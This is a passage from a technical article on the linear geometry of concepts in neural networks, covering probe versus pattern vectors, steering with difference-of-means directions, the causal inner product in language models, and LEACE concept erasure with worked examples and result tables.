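The columns of W are the filters, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data, and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the readings s = Wᵀx. Since ΣₓW contains the covariances between the data and the readings, the formula regresses the data on the readings. It estimates how much each entry of the data changes when a reading rises by one unit. For the two electrodes, it gives the correct answer, (1, 0). *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder.

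Researchers often convert one classifier at a time, with a = Σₓw, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* does. This shortcut causes problems when the concept is correlated with others.

### When concepts occur together

Return to the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the beard and necktie values each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5 across the photographs. Without noise, the covariance matrix of the representations is A Cov(z) Aᵀ. Converting the exact beard probe b₁ into a pattern gives

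Σₓ b₁ = a₁ + 0.5a₂ = (1.3, 0.4)

The probe was perfect, but the pattern includes half a unit of the necktie direction, a₂. The necktie pattern is likewise 0.5a₁ + a₂. The two patterns have a cosine of 0.95, although the directions in which the network stores the concepts have a cosine of only 0.6.

The difference of means has the same error, as it did in the earlier sample of photographs. If beards and neckties are equally common and their labels correlate at 0.5, the difference is again a₁ + 0.5a₂. Converting a classifier fitted by least squares always gives a multiple of the difference of means, so the conversion can't correct the error.

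Without noise, a least-squares regression of the beard label on the representation returns b₁ exactly, however strongly beards and neckties are correlated. With noise, the necktie value helps predict the beard label because the two are correlated, so the regression no longer removes it completely from the beard reading. If the beard and necktie values have variance 1 and every entry of the representation has noise of variance 1, the best weights are about (0.44, 0.01). These weights point almost exactly along a₁, and each unit of necktie raises the beard reading by 0.27.

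Fitting all the labels jointly gives the representation vectors without the mixing:

A = Cov(x, z) Cov(z)⁻¹

Here Cov(x, z) contains the covariances between the entries of the representation and the labels. Its columns are the two mixed patterns, (1.3, 0.4) and (1.1, 0.8). Multiplying by Cov(z)⁻¹ subtracts 0.67 times the second pattern from 1.33 times the first, which gives (1, 0), the beard vector. This is an ordinary multiple regression of the representation on both labels. In effect, it compares portraits that differ in the beard but have the same necktie label.

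Haufe and colleagues' formula does the same if W contains accurate probes for both concepts and we invert the whole matrix Σₛ instead of dividing by one variance. But the formula uses predicted values rather than true labels, a distinction made in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*. Errors in the probes therefore carry over into the patterns, so regressing directly on the labels is safer when they are available.

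Joint regression needs labels for every concept that is correlated with the ones of interest. If bearded people wear eyeglasses more often than others with the same neckwear, and eyeglasses are unlabelled, the beard vector will include part of the eyeglasses direction. If eyeglasses are equally common in all four combinations of beard and necktie, omitting them doesn't change the beard vector on average, even if the two directions are close. When measuring coordinates, however, omitting a concept distorts the result if its direction overlaps with the others, even if the concept is uncorrelated with them.

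Separating the two vectors also requires examples in which one concept appears without the other. If every bearded person wore a necktie and nobody else did, Cov(z) would have no inverse and the data would determine only the sum a₁ + a₂. An imperfect correlation of r between the labels multiplies the sampling variance of each estimated vector by 1/(1 − r²), the same factor by which a cosine of r between two directions multiplies the noise variance of a coordinate. If half of 1,000 people were bearded, half wore neckties and the correlation were 0.95, the separation would depend on only about 25 portraits that show one without the other.

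Even with good labels, the regression assumes that a beard adds the same vector with or without a necktie. If the two vectors differ, the regression gives a kind of average of them.

### From brain recordings to neural networks

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) brought this distinction into the study of image classifiers. It treats the input to a neuron as the sum of a signal, which determines the neuron's output, and a distractor, which the weights have to cancel. In the paper's example, the signal lies along (1, 0), the distractor lies along (1, 1), and the best weights are (1, −1), perpendicular to the distractor. If the distractor rotates, the weights must rotate with it, even if the signal stays fixed. If there is no structured distractor, only noise that is equally strong in every direction, the weights point along the signal.

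They tested every neuron in VGG-16, an image classifier, to find out which case applies in practice. They estimated the signal in a neuron's input, subtracted it and measured how well a linear predictor could still recover the neuron's output from the remainder. A good estimate should leave little to recover. The weight vector did reasonably well in the first layer but barely better than a random direction in the higher layers. The pattern of Haufe and colleagues, which for a single neuron is the covariance between input and output divided by the variance of the output, did much better in the convolutional layers.

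But when Kindermans and colleagues applied the various estimates to the whole network, ranking image patches by importance and blanking them out in that order, the simple pattern did slightly worse than the weights. A version with separate patterns for active and inactive neurons did best by a wide margin.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to concept activation vectors, which are learned directions for concepts that people have labelled. Researchers usually take these vectors from classifier weights, but Pahde and colleagues used the pattern instead, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two class means.

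They could check the result because they had added some of the concepts themselves, for example by printing timestamps on photographs of skin lesions. Comparing the network's representations of the same image with and without the timestamp gives the true direction. The difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The weights were better for identifying which images contained the concept. The theory predicts both results.

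Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising sensitivity along the estimated direction. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the evidence behind a prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with classifier weights. In ResNet-18, that share hardly changed with any method, but accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the difference of means and to at most 0.60 with classifier weights. Accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76. The paper left correlated concepts to future work, and Erogullari and colleagues later studied them.

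### Reading and steering with one fitted direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proposed a method for finding both vectors in language models. It estimates the representation vector as θ, the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements. To detect the feature, it uses Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations after subtracting each group's mean. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression finds this same vector given enough data.

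In the beard example, suppose that neckties vary independently of beards with variance v and that every entry also has noise of variance σ². The corrected vector then points along

a₁ − 0.6 · v/(v + σ²) · a₂

If neckties vary as much as the noise, the best probe is 16 degrees from a₁. If they vary nine times as much, it is 33 degrees from a₁, and without noise it is b₁ itself, 37 degrees from a₁. The best probe depends on which other features vary in the data, but a₁ does not. This is why Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements.

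They also tested which vector changes a model's answers. They fitted directions on statements about cities or the sizes of numbers, then added them to the representations of false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The model had to label each statement true or false. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as in true ones.

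| Statements used for fitting | LLaMA-2-13B, logistic regression | LLaMA-2-13B, difference of means | LLaMA-2-70B, logistic regression | LLaMA-2-70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

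The difference of means scored higher in every comparison in the table, even though the two kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Its lead was large in the smaller model and mostly small in the larger one. For edits from true to false, both methods scored at least 0.89 in the larger model, and logistic regression scored slightly higher on both sets of city statements.

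The negations in the second row are meant to separate truth from association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association correlates with truth in plain statements about cities and with falsehood in negated ones, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". Mixing the two kinds of statement should therefore remove association from the difference of means without anyone having to label it. This mixing improved the results for cities in both models. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the steering much worse in the smaller model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

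Those models are from 2023, and more recent papers differ on how far apart the two vectors are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 classifiers across 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The pattern and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99, but as the least-squares case shows, that agreement is nearly automatic.

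In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), by contrast, the logistic regression weights and the difference of means for compassion were nearly identical, with average cosines of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80. The paper attributes the 0.80 to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples, and suggests that logistic regression may be the better choice when groups overlap because it separates them more accurately. More accurate separation is a good reason to prefer logistic regression for detection, but the direction that separates two groups better may not be the one that carries the concept.

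Part of the disagreement may come from regularisation, the penalty on large weights that most classifiers use. In the formula above, a simple version of this penalty increases σ², as extra noise would, and moves the probe from b₁ back towards a₁. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the two vectors as ends of a continuous family, with weak regularisation at the "probe end" and strong regularisation at the "mean-difference end". The same numerical penalty can put two models at different points in the family, because the scale of their representations differs greatly. A cosine between classifier weights and a difference of means is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the penalty was relative to the variance of the data.

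The difference of means is also easier to reproduce. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split a set of topics in half and fitted a direction on each half. In the smaller of two models, the directions from the two halves of the English text had a cosine similarity of 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for classifier weights. For Hausa the figures were 0.71 and 0.30, and for Yoruba neither method gave a repeatable direction. The ranking might change with other layers or a different penalty, since the paper fixed both. A repeatable direction can also be wrong. In the example with labels that correlate at 0.5, the difference of means for beards would include about half a unit of the necktie direction in every random half of the photographs, so the two halves would give nearly the same incorrect vector.

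## Whether a different inner product makes unrelated concepts orthogonal

All the angles so far come from the ordinary dot product, but a different inner product can make different vectors orthogonal. In the beard example, let M be the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and define the inner product of u and v as uᵀMv. The beard direction a₁ = (1, 0) and the necktie direction a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart by the dot product, but orthogonal under M. M also maps each direction to its dual vector, with Ma₁ = b₁ and Ma₂ = b₂.

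For any set of directions in which none is a weighted sum of the others, some inner product makes them all orthogonal, so we learn nothing about a few chosen directions by making them orthogonal. We would learn more if a single inner product, chosen without reference to particular concepts, made unrelated concepts orthogonal but not related ones.

### What a language model's outputs leave open

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed such an inner product for language models. A language model makes its final prediction with two kinds of vectors. The embedding λ(x), in their narrow sense of the word, is the last layer's representation of the text x so far. The unembedding γ(y) is a fixed vector for each word y in the vocabulary. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)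 The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The probabilities depend only on dot products between an embedding and an unembedding. If we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix T and every embedding by the transpose of T⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose that γ(queen) − γ(king) is (1, 0), that γ(roi) − γ(king) is (0.6, 0.8), and that a text has the embedding (2, 1). Both differences have a dot product of 2 with the embedding, so the model gives "queen" and the French "roi" each about 7.4 times the probability of "king". If T moves the differences to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the embedding moves to (2, 2), and both dot products are still 2. The angle between the differences changes from 53 to 90 degrees, but the model's output stays the same.

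Parallel differences stay parallel under any T, so linear structure is less arbitrary than angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the two versions in the example are treated as the same model, the angle is not a property of that model.

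### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. Separability depends on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur, so beards and neckties are separable even though they often appear together in CelebA.

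A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, Park and colleagues start from word pairs that differ in a single concept W, such as king/queen and man/woman. If the difference between the two words' unembeddings points in the same direction for every pair, that direction, γ̄_W, represents the concept. The dot product of γ̄_W with a text's embedding gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor, so γ̄_W is a probe vector for the embedding.

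Steering requires a second vector, λ̄_W, which raises the concept when added to the embedding and has no effect on any separable concept Z. That means

λ̄_W · γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W · γ̄_Z = 0

This is the dual-basis condition, except that the probe vectors are known and the representation vector is unknown. Park and colleagues prove that Mγ̄_W is the required vector if M defines a causal inner product and there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

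Finding M directly would require knowing the directions of thousands of separable concepts, so they instead assume that the readings λ̄_W · γ and λ̄_Z · γ of separable concepts are uncorrelated when γ belongs to a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random vocabulary entry is French barely helps you guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Every entry is equally likely to be drawn, however rare it is in actual text, so the assumption could still hold if French texts were mostly about men.

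Let d be the number of dimensions and let the columns of U be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, scaled to length 1 under M. The two requirements are then

UᵀMU = I and UᵀM Cov(γ) MU = a diagonal matrix

where I is the identity matrix and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. The first equation says that MU is the transpose of U⁻¹. Substituting this into the second and inverting both sides shows that UᵀCov(γ)⁻¹U is diagonal too. The d directions are therefore orthogonal under

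M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

This solution isn't unique, because each concept has a free scale factor, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these factors. Any choice keeps the d directions orthogonal but changes the angles between mixtures of them. The theorem also assumes as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, which would be 4,096 in their test model.

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening subtracts the mean unembedding and multiplies by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. Some concept erasure methods also use whitening, but with the covariance of the representations.

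### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts: 22 from a standard collection of analogies, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and rare synonyms. Each concept had between 4 word pairs (pronouns and their possessives) and 63 (singular and plural nouns). For each word pair, they compared the difference between the two words' vectors with the average difference for the concept's remaining pairs. In 26 concepts, the pairs matched this average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was thing-to-part, as in bus/seats.

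Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal. Ten concepts about verb forms overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with three of the four language pairs. Park and colleagues attribute this to different spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns.

Part of this pattern follows from the concepts' definitions, because some of them share a language. If English, French and German had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the English-to-French and French-to-German directions would have a cosine of −0.5, because one adds the French vector and the other subtracts it. In LLaMA-2, English-to-French overlapped with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish but was nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish.

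Park and colleagues were surprised to find that the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 nearly orthogonal. The causal inner product did better. For example, it removed most of the overlap between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. The difference was larger in Gemma-2B, where only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

They also steered the model by adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W to its final embedding. For the text "Long live the", the model's top prediction changed from "king" to "queen" as they added more of the male-to-female vector, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. They used 15 texts, but the number makes no difference to this measurement, because the added vector changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by its dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king), whatever the text. The test therefore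 confirms a property of the unembeddings and involves no later computation in the network except the final softmax.

### Random concepts are nearly orthogonal too

In 2024 Golechha and co-authors applied the same whitening to groups of words that had no reason to be orthogonal. Joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, came out nearly orthogonal. So did arbitrary collections of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They got the same result after replacing Gemma's unembeddings with random numbers. The joy and sadness result is the least damaging, because a text can express both emotions and the two may well count as separable. The arbitrary collections are more damaging because they show that near-orthogonality can appear without any meaningful concepts.

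Geometry explains most of this. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when d is 4,096. The angle between them is then within about one degree of 90.

Whitening strengthens the effect. If nearly all the variation in the unembeddings were spread evenly over 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, random vectors would have typical cosines of about 0.1. Whitening spreads the variation over all the dimensions, which lowers the typical cosine to 1/64. For 32,000 words in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square dot product between different words after whitening is at most 0.015 times their average squared length. This holds for any unembeddings that span the space, trained or random.

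Related concepts can still have a cosine clearly above 0, because a concept's direction is an average over several word pairs. Suppose two concepts have 20 word pairs each, and the differences within each concept are perpendicular. If every difference from one concept has a cosine of 0.015 with every difference from the other, the small shared component survives the averaging, and the two averages have a cosine of 0.3. A cosine that large would be informative, whereas one near 0 would be expected without any structure.

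Park and colleagues replied with evidence about hierarchies, the subject of their follow-up paper. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It predicts that the step from a category to a subcategory is orthogonal to the category's own vector:

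(v_mammal − v_animal) · v_animal = 0

In Gemma, the cosine between these two vectors was indeed close to 0. Replacing the parent category with a random one gave a cosine that was not close to 0, so high dimensionality alone could not explain the result.

Lee and colleagues argue that the contrast with random parents is mostly trivial, because the random comparison had to produce a value far from 0. When a random category r replaces "animal", the expression becomes v_mammal · v_r − v_r · v_r. The first term is close to 0 in high dimensions, but the second is the squared length of v_r, which cannot be 0. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71.

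In another, more informative control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which destroyed the meaning of each category but kept every "mammal" inside the set of "animals". The orthogonality remained, so overlapping word lists are enough to produce it. When they used separate words to estimate the parent and the child, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones. This suggests that animal words share a component that extends to words outside the list used to find it. That is real structure, but it concerns related concepts, so it doesn't support the claim that separable concepts are orthogonal because they are separable.

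*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchies differently, deriving them from how often words appear near one another. In embeddings from word2vec, an older method that learns from nearby words, the main axes of variation separate broad branches of WordNet first and finer branches later. Language models show the same pattern. The paper concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

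### Overlap between languages

More recently, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the causal inner product in *When Language Representations Interact* to study all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other. Whitening alone can produce this result, so they examined the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages.

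The Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French texts from Spanish ones, although it was built from neither language, while the male-to-female direction did not separate them. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation, as they did in LLaMA-2. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect spelling rather than a deeper representation of language families. Shuffled word lists would help show how much similarity to expect by chance.

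Adding a language direction shifted the log-odds of individual words as intended, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English might partly work in Spanish or Portuguese, and less well in more distant languages. The overlap makes this plausible, but they did not test any filters. All eight languages are Germanic or Romance and use the Latin alphabet.

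### Why training may favour right angles

The output probabilities don't determine the angles, but training might. Many solutions fit the data equally well, and gradient descent tends to find particular ones. Changing coordinates with T can change which solution it finds, even though the model can give the same outputs in either coordinate system.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analysed this in a simplified model of language, where each word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts and a text fixes some of them and leaves others open. If the text makes clear that the person is female, "king" should have a probability of 0. The softmax can only approach 0, so training keeps increasing the relevant dot products. They prove, for a simplified part of this training problem, that the vector differences within word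 pairs for one concept all end up pointing the same way. With suitable starting values, the corresponding differences between text embeddings align with them too.

Unrelated concepts then have orthogonal directions. Suppose gender and language are statistically independent and a text doesn't reveal the gender. Adding the information that the next word is French should not change the odds of female over male. These odds depend on the dot product of the embedding with the gender direction, so the change in the embedding must be orthogonal to that direction. If this change also lines up with the language direction among the unembeddings, the gender and language directions are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

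In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions, even directly dependent concepts had nearly orthogonal vectors. A likely reason, according to Jiang and colleagues, is that training makes the vectors long by pushing the dot products within each concept towards infinity, while the dot products between different concepts stay moderate. If two vectors of length 10 have a dot product of 2, their cosine is only 0.02. This may help explain why the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. It would not explain the results for Gemma, and Jiang and colleagues caution that their conditions can fail in real language models. A network with far more concepts than dimensions also has less room for orthogonal vectors, and may benefit from storing related words close together, as Prieto and colleagues found.

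These results apply only to the last layer, because Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both start from the softmax formula, which turns the model's final embedding into word probabilities. A representation at an earlier layer still has to pass through later, non-linear layers, and no single table of word vectors determines how they use it. Lee and colleagues warn against using the theorems to justify claims about earlier layers. This is a serious restriction for steering, because the studies of sentiment and detoxification in their survey found the strongest effects in the middle layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a separate framework to study hierarchies in intermediate layers. It also covers names such as "Babe Ruth", which the earlier method excluded because they consist of several tokens.

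A recent theorem gives a different reason to expect right angles in image models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what representations must look like for a classifier to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. They assume a fixed network that turns images into vectors, yes-or-no concepts, and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The training images may cover either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus one variant for each concept. Whichever such training set is used, the classifier must learn to label all combinations correctly and give the same probabilities. Under these conditions, each representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changes in different concepts must be orthogonal. They also prove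 the converse.

For example, suppose that a portrait with neither a beard nor a necktie is represented by (0, 0), a beard adds (1, 0), and a necktie adds (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent on this loss approaches the classifier with the widest margin between portraits with and without beards. If the training set contains portraits with neither feature, portraits with only a beard, and portraits with only a necktie, that classifier's weights point along the dual vector b₁, and it also correctly classifies portraits with both features.

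If the training portraits instead show neither feature, a beard alone, or both a beard and a necktie, the weights point along a₁, with a threshold of 0.5. A portrait with only a necktie scores 0.6, so the classifier wrongly labels it as bearded. With perpendicular directions of the same lengths, both training sets produce the same classifier, which labels all four combinations correctly.

This doesn't conflict with the proof by Garg and colleagues that networks can store readable features at oblique angles. Their proof requires only that an accurate probe exists, whereas Uselis and colleagues require gradient descent to find the same probe from every permitted selection of combinations. Uselis and colleagues describe this demanding condition as an idealisation, and superposition also rules it out as an exact description.

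Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families match this ideal, using images with known combinations of properties such as shape, size and colour. A sum of one vector per concept explained about 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the relevant part of the whitened representations, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Models whose representations fitted this sum better were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but comparing existing models can't show that the geometry caused the accuracy.

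The average cosine between changes in different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained network. The random vectors in the objection to Park and colleagues were already nearly orthogonal, but an untrained image network's vectors are less evenly spread. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain the near-right angles in these models, and training seems to have contributed to them.

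## Theorems and tests on erasing one concept with least damage to others

Whitening also helps to remove one concept from a network's representations while changing them as little as possible. An employer might want to erase gender from the representations that a model uses to screen job applications, and a researcher might erase a concept from a language model to find out how much the model relies on it.

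*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. The method generally uses an oblique projection.

### What an eraser has to remove

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean representation. For beards, portraits with and without them would need the same average representation. The result applies to any convex loss function, including those used to train logistic regression and support vector machines.

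Equal means are enough because, by Jensen's inequality, replacing every portrait with the mean of its class cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the two means are equal, this replacement turns all portraits into the same point, so the classifier gives them all the same output and can't beat the best constant guess. It therefore can't beat that guess on the original portraits either. Conversely, if a constant guess already minimises the cross-entropy loss, no small change to the classifier's weights can lower it, which is possible only if the means are equal.

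Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between every entry of the representation and the label. Let Σ_XZ be the matrix of these covariances. A linear map P turns it into PΣ_XZ, so P erases the concept exactly when

PΣ_XZ = 0

For a yes-or-no concept, Σ_XZ is a single vector, δ, which is a multiple of the difference of means. Every eraser must send δ to zero, so it sends two portraits that differ by a multiple of δ to the same point. The condition doesn't determine which point, so an eraser can be orthogonal or oblique.

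### Why the smallest change is oblique

LEACE chooses the P that minimises the mean squared distance between the old and new representations. For data with mean zero, the solution is

P* = I − W⁺ P_(WΣ_XZ) W

Here W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and P_(WΣ_XZ) is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. LEACE whitens the data, projects the concept away orthogonally and then reverses the whitening. Reversing the whitening stretches the space again, so the projection is usually oblique in the original space. If the mean isn't zero, LEACE subtracts it first and adds it back at the end.

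For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

x − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE measures the concept with the least-squares probe vector, Σ⁻¹δ, and subtracts along δ. The orthogonal eraser uses δ for both steps and gives x − δ(δᵀx)/(δᵀδ).

Suppose that representations have two entries with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that δ lies along the first axis. The second entry then has the same mean in both classes and reveals nothing about the concept to a linear classifier. The two erasers give:

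| Eraser | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (0, x₂) | 1 |
| Oblique (LEACE) | (0.6x₂, x₂) | 0.64 |

The orthogonal eraser sets the first entry to zero. LEACE replaces it with 0.6x₂, the best linear guess of the first entry from the second. That guess accounts for 36 percent of the first entry's variance, so LEACE loses only the remaining 64 percent.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two-entry vectors. The first entry is a coin flip of +1 or −1, independent of the concept. The concept is also +1 or −1, and the second entry is the sum of the coin flip and the concept. The orthogonal eraser sets the second entry to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. The oblique eraser sets the second entry equal to the first, which removes exactly what the concept contributed, for a mean squared change of 1.

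The choice of inner product matters a great deal for angles but not here, because the same P* minimises the mean squared change under every inner product. In suitable coordinates, the squared change is a weighted sum of the squared changes in individual entries. Minimising the change in each entry is a separate regression problem, and its solution doesn't depend on the weights.

Orthogonal projection is sometimes the best choice too. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common way to suppress a concept, subtracting a representation's component along the difference of means δ, is equivalent to LEACE if the data have mean zero and are already white. For a single yes-or-no concept in centred data, the two are equivalent if δ is an eigenvector of Σ. There is no particular reason to expect real representations to meet either condition.

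An editor who knows the label of every portrait can make an even smaller change by shifting each class so that its mean matches the overall mean. If the two classes in the example are equally common and their means are 0.8 apart, each portrait moves by 0.4, for a mean squared change of 0.16, compared with 0.64 for LEACE. Most of the change that LEACE makes in this example is therefore needed only because it does not know the labels.

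### The first tests

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with several earlier methods. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, removes its weight vector with an orthogonal projection, and repeats this until classifiers can no longer predict the concept. Because classifier weights generally differ in direction from δ, each round leaves part of the difference between the means. In the two-entry example, the least-squares weights lie along (1, −0.6), and removing them would leave the difference about half as long. RLACE instead trains an orthogonal projection against a classifier trained to recover the concept.

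The first test erased gender from the vectors that BERT, a language model from 2018, produced for short biographies of people in various professions. The eraser edited one last-layer vector per biography. LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

A classifier then predicted each person's profession from the edited vectors with 77.3 percent accuracy, compared with 79.3 percent on the original vectors. The true-positive gap is the difference between the shares of women and men in a profession whom the classifier labels correctly, averaged over professions as a root mean square. It fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 percent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158.

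Erasing gender therefore did not make the predictions fair. A likely reason is that LEACE equalizes the mean representations of women and men overall, but the means for female and male nurses may still differ. A retrained classifier can use the differences that remain within a profession.

Another test removed parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from one layer of BERT at a time. With 18 possible tags, LEACE removes 17 dimensions to make the mean embeddings of all the tags equal. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The two methods also led to different conclusions about which layers use parts of speech. INLP did the most damage to BERT's word predictions at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. An eraser that removes hundreds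 of dimensions gives little information about where a network uses the concept.

Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models. An edit in one layer alters the representations in all later layers, so they fitted and applied the erasers one layer at a time, from first to last. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0 with an orthogonal projection. The table shows the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

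| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random subspaces of the same dimension hardly changed the loss, so the models depend on the erased directions. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models tested. This is good evidence for LEACE as a method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using an oblique rather than an orthogonal projection, because SAL also lacks the step that restores the mean.

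The LEACE runs weren't purely LEACE either. LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the two-entry example, it moves (0, 1) to (0.6, 1). At certain layers of some models, LEACE made the representations grow until the computation failed. When an eraser increased the total variance, the researchers mixed in enough of SAL's projection to restore the original variance. The mixture still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two erasers also satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0.

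After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. Losing part-of-speech information can't fully explain this, because token frequencies contain no information about context. Some of the damage probably came from giving the later layers inputs unlike those in training. The loss therefore overstates how much the models depend on parts of speech, even with the less destructive eraser. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

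### Protecting a correlated concept

LEACE keeps the total change small but doesn't protect any particular concept. In the earlier example, the network stores beards along a₁ = (1, 0) and neckties along a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the beard and necktie values have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The covariance of the representation with the beard label is δ = a₁ + 0.5a₂. Without noise, LEACE reads the beard value exactly and subtracts that many units of δ, so it subtracts half a unit of necktie for each unit of beard.

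When two concepts are correlated, a linear eraser can't completely remove one without changing the other, even if the network stores them in perpendicular directions. For example, if neckties and beards are correlated and erasing the beard concept left the necktie value unchanged, a classifier could still use that value to guess who has a beard.

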